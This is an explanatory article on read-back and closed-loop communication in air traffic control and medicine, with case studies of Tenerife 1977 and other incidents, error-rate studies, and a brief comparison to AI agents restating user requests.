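# Read-back and closed-loop communication in aviation and medicine as models for confirmation between users and AI agents

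## What a read-back is and which errors it can catch

Read-back is a safety procedure for spoken instructions. The receiver of an instruction repeats it, or its critical parts, to the sender before or while acting on it, so that the sender can correct a misunderstanding in time. Pilots do this with air traffic controllers, and nurses do it with doctors who order a drug by telephone. Some AI agents (AI systems that carry out a user's instructions by, for example, sending messages or changing files and bookings) do something similar when they restate the user's request as they understood it.

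### The three steps

A controller told an aircraft with the call sign Faroe Line 453 to "squawk two seven six two", which meant setting the transponder, the device that identifies the aircraft on the radar screen, to code 2762. The pilot answered "two seven sixty one squawk", getting the last digit wrong. Jameel and Helmke (2023) reproduced the exchange from radio recordings, with new voices for privacy, in *Lessons Learned from the Speech Recognition and Understanding project HAAWAII*.

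The controller's message is the instruction, and the pilot's reply is the read-back. In the hear-back, the controller must listen to the reply, notice that 2761 is not 2762, and give the code again. The whole exchange is called closed-loop communication. If the controller does not correct the wrong code, that is a hear-back error. *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, by Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues, describes two other ways the loop can fail, which are that the pilot does not read back at all or that the controller answers a wrong read-back with a wrong correction.

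Sometimes a controller has to ask for a read-back more than once. In a sample exchange from Flight Safety Australia's *The importance of correct radio calls and readbacks*, a controller sends an aircraft to "holding point alpha eight, runway two niner right". The pilot reads back the taxi route but omits "holding point" and the runway number. The controller repeats the instruction. The pilot supplies the number but still omits "holding point", so the controller asks a third time, for those words alone. The controller could not tell from the incomplete read-backs whether the pilot had understood the instruction.

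### What a reply proves

"Roger" is an acknowledgement, a reply that shows that a message arrived but not how the receiver understood it. According to ANAC's *roger*, a glossary entry from Brazil's civil aviation authority, the word means "I have received all of your last transmission", and pilots should not use it to answer a yes-or-no question. The pilot of Faroe Line 453 could have replied "roger" after hearing either 2761 or 2762.

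Repeating the code from memory is better, because the sender can hear a wrong digit. But people can repeat sounds without taking them in, and a pilot who repeats the code correctly may still set the wrong number on the dial. Writing the instruction down and reading it back from the note partly addresses this problem, because the sender is then checking the same note that the receiver will act from. Hospitals require this for telephone orders. AVweb's *Hear Back, Read Back* advises pilots that a correct read-back of a clearance (the controller's authorisation to do a stated thing) starts with careful, legible notes.

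A paraphrase gives the instruction in the receiver's own words. Pilots' read-backs are often partly repetition and partly paraphrase. In an example from Helmke and colleagues, a controller tells a pilot to "reduce one eight zero knots" until four miles from a radio beacon and then to contact the tower on 118.700. The pilot answers "one eighty to DME four tower one eighteen seven", which keeps all of the values but few of the controller's words. A "verbatim" read-back in aviation therefore preserves the values exactly and rewords the rest fairly freely.

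ANAC's *readback* quotes the official definition from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets the rules. Under that definition, the purpose of a read-back is "confirmation of correct reception". This is a limited aim, because someone can receive a message correctly without understanding it.

### How much evidence is enough

Ordinary conversation relies on far weaker evidence of understanding than a read-back. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, drew on a large collection of recorded British conversations to argue that uttering the right sentence is not enough to tell somebody something. Speaker and listener must also reach a shared belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", a process they called grounding. The criterion depends on the stakes. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations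 With and Through Computers*, gives the example of a man arranging to meet someone. If he hates being stood up in public, he will want strong evidence that the other person has understood.

Clark and Schaefer ranked the evidence a listener can give, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. The listener goes on paying attention.
2. The listener makes a relevant next move, such as answering the question.
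3. The listener acknowledges, with a nod or "uh huh".
4. The listener demonstrates what they understood, for instance by a paraphrase.
5. The listener displays the speaker's words by repeating them verbatim.

Clark and Schaefer also distinguish hearing an utterance correctly from understanding what the speaker meant by it. By their account, a repetition shows what the listener heard, while a paraphrase shows what the listener understood. Verbatim display therefore ranks highest only as evidence of what the listener heard. It confirms nearly everything that matters about a transponder code but very little about a request like "tidy up my calendar", since a listener could repeat that sentence perfectly without knowing which meetings to delete.

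People seem to repeat information back when its exact form matters. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time, which people don't usually do with gossip. They argue that the two parties try to keep their combined effort as low as the purpose allows. The same reasoning supports the aviation practice of requiring read-back only for critical items, such as runways and altitudes. Effort also depends on the medium. Speech fades at once, but typed messages stay visible to both parties, so a user typing to an AI agent can scroll up to compare them.

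A read-back could itself be misheard, which raises the question of when to stop checking. Clark and Schaefer argue that each round needs weaker evidence than the one before. In one of their recordings, a speaker gives a book number, "F six two"; the other repeats it, the first says "yes", and the second says "thanks very much" and moves on. On the radio, the last round is often silence. A controller who has heard a correct read-back can turn to the next aircraft without replying, but a controller who wasn't listening does the same, and the pilot can't tell which has happened. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, argues more generally that apparent acceptance can hide a misunderstanding because people readily take silence for agreement.

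### Five failure points

Flight Safety Foundation (1995) describes one of the many schemes researchers have used to classify radio errors. It has ten categories, including transposed numbers and words that sound alike. A shorter list, arranged by where the error enters the exchange, is enough for judging read-back.

1. The sender misspeaks. The flight record gives the code 1234 and the controller says 1243.
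2. Words are lost or altered. The controller says 2762 and the pilot takes down 2761.
3. Words arrive but are misunderstood. In one of Clark and Schaefer's recordings a speaker asks who "evaluates" a property, meaning who sets the asking price, and the listener names the building society's surveyor.
4. The instruction itself is a mistake. A doctor orders penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it, says so clearly, and the nurse hears every word.
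5. A correctly understood instruction is carried out wrongly. The pilot reads back 2762 and then dials 2726.

A verbatim read-back is good at exposing lost or altered words but much worse at catching the sender's own slips. EUROCONTROL's *The Phonological What?* (2006) gives the example of a controller who means 1234 but says 1243, and explains the problem by the way people hold sounds in short-term memory. The pilot correctly reads back 1243, and the controller compares the reply with the sound of the instruction instead of with the record. The two match, and the controller can detect the match without thinking about the number. The remedy is to compare the read-back with something written. ICAO's *Importance of ATC Readback and Hearback* (2025), a paper that Pakistan presented to a regional meeting, includes a checklist for observing whether controllers check each read-back against the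 flight strip, the written note of an aircraft's clearance.

Repeating a message word for word doesn't reveal an error when the receiver heard the words correctly but misunderstood them. Flight Safety Foundation (1992) printed an account of a pilot who climbed through an assigned 10,000 feet because he thought the co-pilot had said "cleared to 11 thousand". The co-pilot had been passing on a report of other traffic at 11,000 feet. Repeating just the number would have sounded right to both of them, but "climbing to eleven thousand" would have sounded wrong to the co-pilot.

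The deadliest example is Flying Tiger 66, a Boeing 747 freighter that was approaching Kuala Lumpur on 19 February 1989 when the controller cleared it to "descend two four zero zero", meaning 2,400 feet. The crew understood "two" as "to", which made the altitude 400 feet. The pilot's read-back, which Albright quotes, was "Okay, four zero zero". The aircraft hit a hillside, and all four people on board died (Aviation Safety Network, *Accident Boeing 747-249F N807FT, Sunday 19 February 1989*).

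Repeating the controller's sounds exactly would not have shown which altitude the pilot understood, because "two four zero zero" and "to four zero zero" sound the same. The pilot's actual read-back was missing a digit, which was evidence of the error, but no correction stopped the descent. A paraphrase, "down to four hundred feet", would have made the error much harder to overlook. Flight Safety Australia (2017) attributes the problem to the wording and notes that the cockpit recording has altitudes in three different styles. The standard phrase, "two thousand four hundred feet", avoids this ambiguity.

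A weakness of paraphrase is that the sender must compare meanings, not just digits. Bensen (2026), in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, reports a coding session in which a frustrated user told an AI model that they would fold the work back into a framework later, but that today they needed to get out of a loop. The model began "Got it" and offered a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'". It had turned a postponed commitment into a ban. The misunderstanding was visible in the reply, but the friendly opening invited the user to skim. Bensen then showed the exchange to models from ten families, and none of them spotted the reversal without help. This is one exchange from Bensen's own sessions, which Bensen alone coded, so it can't show how common such reversals are. It does show that a restatement can expose an error without anyone noticing it.

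Repeating or paraphrasing an instruction cannot expose a mistake in the instruction itself or a wrong action afterwards. A nurse who knows about the allergy may object to the penicillin, but a nurse who doesn't will read the order back correctly. A doctor who hears the order again may reconsider it, but that is mostly luck. The pilot dials 2726 after the read-back is over, so somebody has to look at the radar screen to catch the error.

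### How much error remains

For the errors that read-back can reach, a short formula gives the share that survives:

residual error rate = e × (1 − s × n × c)

Here e is the rate at which receivers misunderstand instructions, in wording or meaning; s is the chance that the misunderstanding shows in the read-back; n is the chance that the sender then notices it; and c is the chance that the correction then succeeds. The chances multiply because the loop removes an error only if all three things happen. Mistaken orders and wrong actions are not included in e, so they add to the resulting error rate.

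Suppose, for illustration, that e = 4%, s = 0.9, n = 0.7 and c = 0.9. Receivers then misunderstand 40 of every 1,000 instructions. The error shows in 36 of those read-backs, the sender notices about 25, and about 23 corrections succeed. About 17 misunderstandings remain, or 1.7% of all instructions. The loop therefore misses more than four in ten errors, even though each step succeeds at least 70% of the time.

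The sender's attention is the factor that varies most in practice. Helmke and colleagues cite studies in which controllers caught 90% of wrong read-backs in en-route control, 63% in airport towers and 50% in radar approach control. They suggest that misses become more common as the number of transmissions rises. In the table, e stays at 4% and n varies. The last column is calculated as if every misunderstanding shows in the read-back and every correction succeeds.

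| Chance that the sender notices (n) | Residual error, s = c = 0.9 | Residual error, s = c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.7 | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 3.4% | 3.2% |

In the bottom row, where the sender is inattentive, perfecting both the read-back and the correction lowers the residual error by only about 0.2 percentage points, while raising n from 0.2 to 0.7 halves it. The loop cannot catch a larger share of errors than the sender notices, so fuller or more accurate read-backs help little if the sender isn't listening. A longer read-back may even lower n because the sender has more to listen to.

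Telling people to pay attention is a weak remedy because many missed read-back errors result from expectation. Wings, an aviation magazine, describes controllers who give the same routine clearance so often that they hear the read-back they are used to. People may also correct fewer misunderstandings when the receiver is a machine. Abbaschian cites a 2016 experiment in which people tried to clear up misunderstandings less often when they knew the words they heard came from an artificial agent.

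Software can check read-backs alongside the controller. The system that Helmke and colleagues tested on recordings from Icelandic airspace caught 71 of 87 read-back errors, a higher share than the tower and approach controllers caught. But it also raised 145 false alarms, about two for every error it caught, and Helmke and colleagues expect controllers to start ignoring a system that interrupts them too often.

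The other way to protect an inattentive sender is to reduce the number of misunderstandings. Halving e from 4% to 2%, with n still at 0.2, leaves an error rate of 1.7%, which is as good as restoring the sender's attention to 0.7. Standard phrases such as "two thousand four hundred feet" reduce e whether or not anyone hears the reply.

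## Tenerife, 1977: how "we are now at take-off" was misunderstood

On 27 March 1977 a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off run at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife, in the Canary Islands, while a Pan Am 747 was still on the runway. The collision killed 583 people and remains the deadliest accident in aviation history. As the KLM aircraft started to move, its first officer was correctly reading an instruction back to the tower.

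### Two aircraft on one runway

Both crews had planned to land at Las Palmas, on the neighbouring island of Gran Canaria, but the airport closed after a bomb went off in its terminal. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the diverted aircraft crowded Los Rodeos so badly that nobody could use the taxiway beside the runway. Departing crews had to taxi along the runway, turn round at the far end and take off in the opposite direction.

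Pan Am followed KLM down the runway, with instructions to leave at the third exit on the left. The Pan Am crew weren't sure which exit that was and asked again. In NOVA's *The Final Eight Minutes*, an annotated transcript taken from the Spanish accident report, the controller answers, "The third one, sir, one, two, three, third, third one." The crew now knew what the controller had said, but they still couldn't match it to the exits they were passing, and one of them wondered aloud whether the controller was counting differently. The accident summary *B742 / B741, Tenerife Canary Islands Spain, 1977* gives a possible reason for their doubt. The third exit required a 150° left turn and then a 150° right turn, while the fourth required a turn of only 35°. Pan Am passed the third exit and continued towards the fourth.

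Low cloud hid both aircraft from the controller, and Time's *What's he doing?* reports that the tower had no ground radar. The controller knew where the aircraft were only from what their crews said on the radio.

### The last minute

The KLM crew needed two separate permissions. A route clearance, which the crew called the "ATC clearance", sets the course and altitude to fly after take-off. A take-off clearance allows the aircraft to start its take-off run. At 1705:41, just after engine power had risen slightly, the first officer told the captain, Jacob Veldhuyzen van Zanten, to wait because they had no ATC clearance. "No, I know that," the captain said. "Go ahead, ask."

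The first officer radioed that KLM was "ready for takeoff and we're waiting for our ATC clearance", which mentioned takeoff and the route clearance in one sentence. The controller replied only about the route. KLM was "cleared to the Papa beacon" and was to climb to flight level 90 (about 9,000 feet) and make a "right turn after takeoff". The reply contained both "cleared" and "takeoff", although the controller had not cleared KLM to take off.

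The next fourteen seconds decided the outcome. The times below come from NOVA's transcript and the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives log, which gives the start and end of each transmission.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1706:09.6 | The KLM first officer begins to read back the route clearance |
| 1706:11.1 | The KLM captain releases the brakes |
| 1706:14.0 | The engines start to accelerate |
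| 1706:17.8 | The read-back ends, with the added words "we're now at take-off" |
| 1706:18.2 | The controller says "Okay" |
| 1706:19.4 | A squeal begins in the KLM cockpit |
| 1706:20.1 | The controller begins "Stand by for take-off, I will call you" |
| 1706:21.8 | The controller finishes |
| 1706:22.1 | The squeal ends |
| 1706:23.4 | Pan Am finishes its own message with its call sign |

The squeal came from two people transmitting on one frequency at the same time. While the controller was telling KLM to stand by, Pan Am's first officer was saying "we are still taxiing down the runway". Either message should have stopped the KLM captain, but they interfered with each other. The KLM crew could clearly hear the controller's "Okay", which came more than a second before the squeal, but the squeal covered the entire instruction to stand by.

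Pan Am's first officer had spoken up to prevent the error that was already happening. McCreary, Pollard and colleagues (1998), in *Human Factors*, write that the Pan Am captain had remarked that KLM might mistake the route clearance for a take-off clearance. His first officer used the pause after "Okay" to report their position, and so talked over the controller.

The instruction to stand by was the most important of the exchange, but nobody closed the loop on it. The KLM crew never acknowledged it, and the controller, who was talking to Pan Am less than four seconds later, did not ask them to.

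The KLM crew had one more chance to catch the misunderstanding. After the squeal, the controller asked Pan Am to report when the runway was clear, and Pan Am replied that it would. The KLM flight engineer heard enough to be worried. "Is he not clear, then?" he asked at 1706:32. The captain did not catch the question, so the engineer repeated it, "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" The captain answered "Oh, yes" emphatically, although he could not see whether this was true, and nobody called the tower to check. The aircraft collided at 1706:47, thirteen seconds after the engineer's second question.

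### Two readings of "at take-off"

The Museum of Flight's *The World's Worst Aircraft Disaster* notes that the phrase could report the aircraft's position (waiting at the take-off point) or its activity (taking off). The controller later stated that he had understood it as a position. The recording is too unclear to rule out that the first officer said "taking off", which McCreary and colleagues give as an alternative.

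The Flight Safety Foundation explains "at take-off" as code-switching, in which a bilingual speaker mixes the patterns of two languages. Dutch speakers can describe an action in progress with *aan het*, roughly "at the", followed by a verb. On this account, the first officer meant "taking off" but used a Dutch construction with English words. The explanation is plausible, but he died in the crash and could not confirm it.

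According to a note in the Spanish report, which the FAA reproduces, the Spanish, American and Dutch investigators already knew how the flight had ended when they first heard the tower recording together, yet "no-one, or hardly anyone" realised that "we are now at take-off" meant KLM was taking off. It would therefore be unfair to say that the controller should obviously have understood.

The captain understood the beacon, altitude and turn correctly, but he mistook permission to fly the route for permission to start the take-off run. A crew that knew the difference would have read the route back in the same words, so the read-back did not expose his mistake. The controller compared the reply with his instruction and found that they matched. The last few words, "we are now at take-off", did not repeat anything he had said, so he had nothing to compare them with. He interpreted them knowing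 that he had not yet cleared KLM to take off.

In the sample exchanges in ICAO's *Manual of Radiotelephony* (2007), a pilot reads back a take-off clearance with the runway number and the words "cleared for take-off". If the KLM first officer had said that, the controller would have known at once that the crew thought they had a clearance he had not given.

"Okay" made matters worse because it can mean several things for which ICAO has separate words. "Correct" means that a statement is accurate, "approved" means that the sender grants permission, and "roger" only acknowledges a message. The controller had already begun several instructions to KLM with "okay" that afternoon, so he probably meant little by it. But the captain, whose first officer had just announced the take-off, could have heard it as approval.

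The Spanish investigators called the "Okay" incorrect but irrelevant, because the take-off had started about six and a half seconds earlier. It came too late to influence the captain's decision to start, but it may have reassured him and made him less likely to stop. The investigators must have thought he still could have stopped, because they also blamed him for not breaking off the take-off when Pan Am reported that it was still on the runway.

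"Stand by for take-off" was also a weak way to stop an aircraft. ICAO defines "standby" as "Wait and I will call you" and notes that it neither approves nor denies a request. To stop an aircraft already on its take-off run, controllers following ICAO's manual say "stop immediately" twice, with the call sign. The Tenerife controller had no reason to say this because he thought the KLM aircraft was standing still.

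### The Spanish and Dutch findings

The *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), by Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, identified the KLM captain's actions as the fundamental cause. He took off without clearance, did not obey the instruction to stand by, did not stop when Pan Am reported that it was still on the runway, and assured his flight engineer that Pan Am had left it. The report lists "inadequate language" only as a contributing factor, along with the simultaneous transmissions, Pan Am's missed exit and the unusual traffic.

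The Netherlands Aviation Safety Board (1979) published its own final report and comments. Aviation Safety Network prints a statement of probable cause that appears to be the Dutch board's, though it doesn't name the author. According to the statement, KLM indeed had no take-off clearance, but the crew left "in the absolute conviction that this clearance had been obtained" because of a misunderstanding that arose from the "mutual use of usual terminology", meaning that both sides had used the ordinary wording of the time.

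The two accounts differ over how reasonable the captain's belief was. The Spanish investigators held that KLM had never asked for take-off clearance. McCreary and colleagues interpreted the same radio call, "ready for takeoff and we're waiting for our ATC clearance", as a request for both permissions. A captain who understood it that way could easily take a reply beginning "you are cleared" as an answer to both. However, the captain also ignored several warnings, and the flight data suggest he was impatient. *B742 / B741, Tenerife Canary Islands Spain, 1977* records a slight rise in power on all four engines before the crew had received any clearance.

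The timing suggests that the captain made an honest mistake. When the first officer objected, the captain waited for the route clearance, and he released the brakes three seconds after the controller had finished giving it. He probably would not have waited if he had been willing to leave without permission. The FAA also concludes that the KLM crew mistook the route clearance for a take-off clearance. This mistake explains why he began the take-off, but it does not excuse his answer to the flight engineer.

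### Fog, working hours and rank

In clear weather the misunderstanding would probably not have led to a collision, because the KLM captain would have seen a 747 in front of him. The Spanish investigators describe drifting layers of cloud that could change visibility between almost nothing and a kilometre within moments. According to the FAA, runway visibility fell from at least 2 kilometres to 300 metres in the 15 minutes before the accident. The cloud removed the one check that did not depend on language. It also gave the captain a reason to hurry, since any improvement might not last.

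A Dutch law of December 1976, meant to keep crews rested, gave him another reason to hurry. Captains were no longer free to extend their crews' working day, and one who exceeded the limit risked a fine, prison or the loss of his licence. While waiting at Tenerife, he radioed KLM's office in Amsterdam, which told him that there should be no problem if he left before a certain time. How much this pressure influenced him is a matter of judgement. The investigators heard "some feeling of anxiety" on the cockpit recording, but they listed the pressure among factors that only "possibly" contributed.

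Rank is the usual explanation for the crew's silence. The captain had 1,545 hours on that type of aircraft, and the first officer had 95. McCreary and colleagues add that the captain had recently tested the first officer's flying and might do so again. The Spanish investigators thought the captain's prestige may have made it hard for the others to imagine him making such an error.

The first officer, who was best placed to object, had already corrected the captain once. When the aircraft began to move again half a minute later, the first officer was busy with the read-back to the tower. By the time he finished, the aircraft had been moving for more than six seconds.

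McCreary and colleagues also cite the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who argued that people under stress fall back on what they learned first. The captain had spent more than ten years as an instructor, and in a flight simulator the instructor plays the controller and gives the take-off clearance. Weick's idea fits the facts, but the recordings cannot confirm it.

### The breakdowns and the five failure points

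| Breakdown | Failure point | What might have exposed or prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The controller addresses KLM 4805 as "8705" | The sender misspeaks | A read-back that ends with the call sign |
| The squeal obscures "stand by" and "still taxiing" | Words are lost or altered | The controller insisting on a reply from KLM |
| Pan Am passes the third exit | Words arrive but are misunderstood | Naming the exit, C3, instead of counting |
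| The captain takes the route clearance as permission to go | Words arrive but are misunderstood | A read-back containing "cleared for take-off" |
| The controller takes "at take-off" as a position | Words arrive but are misunderstood | Asking KLM to confirm that it was holding |
| The controller gives a route clearance to a crew about to take off | The instruction itself is a mistake, by later rules | Giving the route before the engines start |

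The wrong call sign did no harm, but it shows how an error can go uncorrected. The first officer left the call sign out of his read-back, so the controller never heard the discrepancy.

Pan Am's missed exit could belong under the fifth failure point, a correctly understood instruction carried out wrongly, if the crew had identified the third exit and decided the turn was too sharp. Their conversation sounds more like confusion, though. The take-off would belong there only if the captain knew he had no clearance. The flight engineer's question is harder to place because he was not giving an instruction. The question is closest to a misunderstanding, since he had understood the radio exchange and the captain had not.

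### Reserving the word "take-off"

The Spanish board recommended keeping the word "take-off" out of route clearances and leaving enough time between the route clearance and the take-off clearance. ICAO's manual now includes both recommendations. Controllers say "take off" only to clear an aircraft for take-off or to cancel that clearance, and otherwise say "departure" or "airborne". They should give the route before the engines start whenever possible, and never while a pilot is lining up or taking off. The FAA's *Departure Procedures* give American controllers a similar rule about the word "take-off". A Tenerife controller following these rules would have given the route much earlier and said "right turn after departure".

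The history of amendments in ICAO's *Air Traffic Management* lists phraseology among the subjects of a revision approved in 1953, so NOVA's account goes too far in crediting the accident with the introduction of standard phrasing worldwide. The first revision after the accident to include radiotelephony phraseology was approved in May 1983 and took effect in June 1984. This fits with *Words in the Air* (Dancer, 1983), a talk in which a British aviation official told a conference in November 1982 that new phraseology was in its final stages at ICAO. Neither source mentions Tenerife or the word "take-off", so 1984 is a likely, but not certain, date for the international rule. The best evidence that the accident prompted the rule is how closely it follows the Spanish recommendation.

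A reserved word helps only if controllers stick to it. SHK (2002), Sweden's accident investigation authority, reported that a controller gave a crew a clearance beginning "after takeoff climb", meaning to clear them for take-off later, but the crew took off. They passed 425 metres from another aircraft, with 213 metres of vertical separation, and there was no danger of a collision because they could see it. The ALL CLEAR initiative's *ICAO Phraseology Reference Guide* warns controllers against this phrase.

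### Training crews to speak up

The flight engineer's problem was communication inside the cockpit, which better wording on the radio would not have fixed. Airlines now address this problem through crew resource management (CRM), which trains captains to listen to their crews and junior members to keep raising their doubts. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, by Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, traces CRM in the United States to a NASA workshop in 1979. Research presented there attributed the human errors in most air crashes to failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. United Airlines began the first comprehensive American programme in 1981.

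Tenerife probably added urgency to a change that was already under way. Helmreich and colleagues connect the early emphasis on assertiveness with a United crash in 1978, after which American investigators criticised the captain for not accepting input from his crew and the flight engineer for not being assertive enough. KLM introduced its own human factors training in the late 1970s, which suggests a response to Tenerife, but the course drew on research from 1972.

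Junior officers at other airlines also stayed silent. McCreary and colleagues cite an American review of 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990, which found that the first officer had failed to monitor and challenge the captain properly in 17.

It is hard to establish whether the training prevents accidents, because crashes are too rare and the courses too varied to compare accident rates. Helmreich and colleagues rely instead on observers of ordinary flights, who found that crews behaved differently after courses that included simulator practice and regular refreshers. Some pilots dismissed the early courses as "charm school". Surveys found that pilots' acceptance of the ideas declined over several years, even with refreshers. Helmreich and colleagues also warn that telling a first officer to be more assertive may have little effect in countries where people rarely question their superiors.

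## Read-back rules in air traffic control and how often they fail

### What pilots must repeat

ICAO's Annex 11, the international standard for air traffic services, obliges pilots to read back the safety-related parts of any clearance or instruction that a controller gives by voice. SKYbrary's *Read-back or Hear-back* (2024), an entry in an online encyclopedia of aviation safety, lists what they must always repeat:

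- route clearances
- clearances and instructions to enter, land on, take off from, hold short of (stop before), cross or backtrack on a runway
- the runway in use, altimeter settings, transponder codes, and instructions about altitude, heading and speed
- transition levels, at which a descending crew switches its altimeters to the local air pressure

Pilots may either read back other instructions or acknowledge them in a way that clearly shows they have understood and will comply. The controller must listen to the read-back and correct any discrepancy at once. PANS-ATM, ICAO's more detailed procedures for controllers, contains the same rule.

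Errors in even the minor-sounding items can be dangerous. One such item is the altimeter setting, the local air pressure that the crew enters so that the altimeter shows the right height. SKYbrary describes a crew approaching Nantes in October 2021 who read back a wrong setting. The controller did not notice, and the aircraft flew about 530 feet too low until a warning system alerted the controller. In May 2022 an Airbus A320 came within six feet of the ground after a controller gave its crew the wrong setting. Better listening could have caught the error at Nantes but not the one in 2022, which the controller made.

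American pilots have fewer obligations. The FAA's training handout *VFR Pattern ATC Readbacks* says they "should" read back altitudes, assigned headings and runway assignments, but that only an instruction to hold short of a runway specifically requires a read-back. Transponder codes, altimeter settings and speeds are not on the American list. Controllers have much the same duty as elsewhere. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) quotes an FAA order that tells them to ensure that whatever pilots read back is correct.

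The difference may matter less in practice. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) examined 47 hours of recordings from eight American en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. Pilots answered the great majority of clearances with a full or partial read-back.

### Call signs, digits and fixed words

Pilots add their call sign to a read-back so that the controller knows who is answering, but they don't always do it. In the wrong read-backs that Cardosi found, pilots gave their complete call sign 58% of the time and none at all 27% of the time. In 29 exchanges, the pilot answered with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and only 39% of these discrepancies led to a correction. Failing to correct them is serious because a crew that accepts another aircraft's clearance can still read it back perfectly.

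Controllers and pilots speak most numbers digit by digit and pronounce nine as "niner" so it doesn't sound like five. Separate digits are easier to hear, but people still swap them. Chen and colleagues reproduce an exchange at Kennedy airport in New York in which the controller told a crew to cross runway "three one left". The pilot read back "one three left", which is a different runway. The controller repeated the entire instruction, and the pilot made the same mistake. The pilot got it right only after the controller said just the runway number, twice.

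A few words have fixed meanings that help pilots and controllers fix problems in an exchange. "Say again" is a request to repeat all of a message or a named part of it. "Negative" can mean "that is not correct", so a controller can use it to reject a wrong read-back before giving the right value. "Unable" means that the pilot cannot comply with an instruction. A pilot who read back an impossible instruction without saying "unable" would seem to have accepted it.

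These words work only if people are willing to use them. SKYbrary warns that pilots who are reluctant to ask may assume the most likely meaning of a half-heard message. They then read back a guess, and most crews take the controller's silence as confirmation.

### How often read-backs are wrong

The best-known measurements come from FAA-sponsored studies of ordinary radio traffic in the 1990s. In the en-route study, a former controller and three pilots reviewed 5,032 controller transmissions, including 3,576 clearances. They found 27 wrong read-backs, or about 0.8% of clearances. Controllers failed to correct three of the 27 (11%), so fewer than one clearance in a thousand ended with an uncorrected wrong read-back.

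Controllers missed three of the 27 errors in the sample. With so few errors, the true share that controllers miss could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 29%. The most common errors, 37% of the total, involved changes of radio frequency. These are usually less dangerous than a wrong altitude, since a pilot who calls on the wrong frequency can often find the right one.

Long clearances accounted for a disproportionate share of the errors. Cardosi counted each item that a pilot could get wrong as one element. "Fly heading 090" has one element, while "turn left heading 090" has two, because the pilot could also turn the wrong way. The error rate doubled from 0.7% for clearances with three elements to 1.4% for those with four. Clearances with five or more elements made up 4% of the sample but 26% of the errors. That is roughly seven errors in 143 clearances, or 5%, compared with about 0.6%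 for all shorter clearances.

In an experiment by Judith Bürki-Cohen, experienced airline pilots listened to recorded clearances through headsets and read them back (Flight Safety Foundation, 1998). The more information a clearance contained, the more often the pilots made mistakes, left something out or asked for a repeat. This makes it less likely that long messages are linked to errors just because controllers send them mainly in difficult situations. Cardosi therefore advised controllers to consider two short transmissions instead of one long one.

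The lower detection rates already given for approach and tower controllers come from similar studies. Cardosi cites Morrow, Lee and Rodvold's analysis of 42 hours of approach recordings, and Chen and colleagues summarise Cardosi's later work on towers. Pilots made errors about as rarely in these settings as en route, but controllers corrected a smaller share of them.

Newer counts are few, and they differ widely. Chen and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Prinzo and colleagues that found an error rate of 6%, with 92% of errors left uncorrected. Helmke and colleagues tested their software on Icelandic recordings from 2020, which contain 87 read-back problems in 2,200 exchanges.

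| Recordings | Read-backs with an error | Errors left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| US en route, 47 hours (Cardosi) | 0.8% | 11% |
| US approach, 42 hours (Morrow and colleagues) | under 1% | about 50% |
| US towers (Cardosi's later studies) | 1% or less | 40% |
| US en route (Prinzo and colleagues) | 6% | 92% |
| Iceland, 7.7 hours (Helmke and colleagues) | 4% of exchanges | 22% |

The studies count different things, so the table does not show that pilots have become several times more careless. About half of the Icelandic problems were missing read-backs, which Cardosi did not count as incorrect read-backs. Chen and colleagues suggest that differences in method may also explain Prinzo's figures.

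Their own analysis of 150 exchanges with ground controllers at Kennedy supports this. Pilots regularly changed the order of an instruction or left out the direction of a turn, and the controllers accepted this, demanding a correction in only three exchanges. A researcher who counted every omission as an error would therefore find many more errors and conclude that controllers "missed" most of them.

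The hold-short instruction is the only one that American pilots must always read back, but nearly one in ten first replies to the Kennedy tower controller's hold-short instructions was incomplete. Of 220 instructions, pilots read back 199 completely. They left out either the runway or the words "hold short" in 12 cases, and both in nine. Controllers caught many of these omissions immediately.

In all of these studies, a recording reveals a misunderstanding only when the pilot says something wrong. The true rate of misunderstanding must therefore be higher than the rate of wrong read-backs, but the recordings can't show by how much.

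Incident reports help explain how errors lead to trouble, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody reports the exchanges that went well. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary reports from pilots and controllers, and William Monan used them in the 1980s to study call-sign confusion and hear-back errors. Connell (1994), in *Pilot and Controller Communications*, describes failures to pass on information as one of the largest categories of problem in the reports. In Europe, van Es (2004) analysed similar incidents in *Air-ground communication safety study*. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of that study, read-back and hear-back errors were the most common communication problem.

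### Why controllers miss wrong read-backs

Controllers miss read-back errors even when traffic is light, so heavy workload does not explain every case. On 5 July 2012, a China Eastern Airbus, registration B2332, was taxiing at Naha airport in Japan while another Airbus approached to land. The tower controller told B2332, "Hold short of Runway One Eight. Report when ready." All three pilots understood "line up and wait", which means to enter the runway and stop there. One of them read that back, and the controller did not correct him. Twenty seconds later, the aircraft crossed the holding line. The controller ordered the other aircraft to abandon its landing when it was about 2.1 nautical miles from the runway, which left ample time to avoid a collision.

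The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2015) reconstructs how a controller mistook a wrong read-back for a correct one. She was holding her headset in her hand because she worried that its cord would restrict her movement, so she heard the reply through a loudspeaker. Another pilot's reply to the ground controller came from a second loudspeaker and overlapped with it for 1.2 seconds, just as the B2332 pilot was saying "line up and wait". The rest of his reply, "Runway One Eight, report ready", was audible and matched her instruction, and she thought she had heard "hold short".

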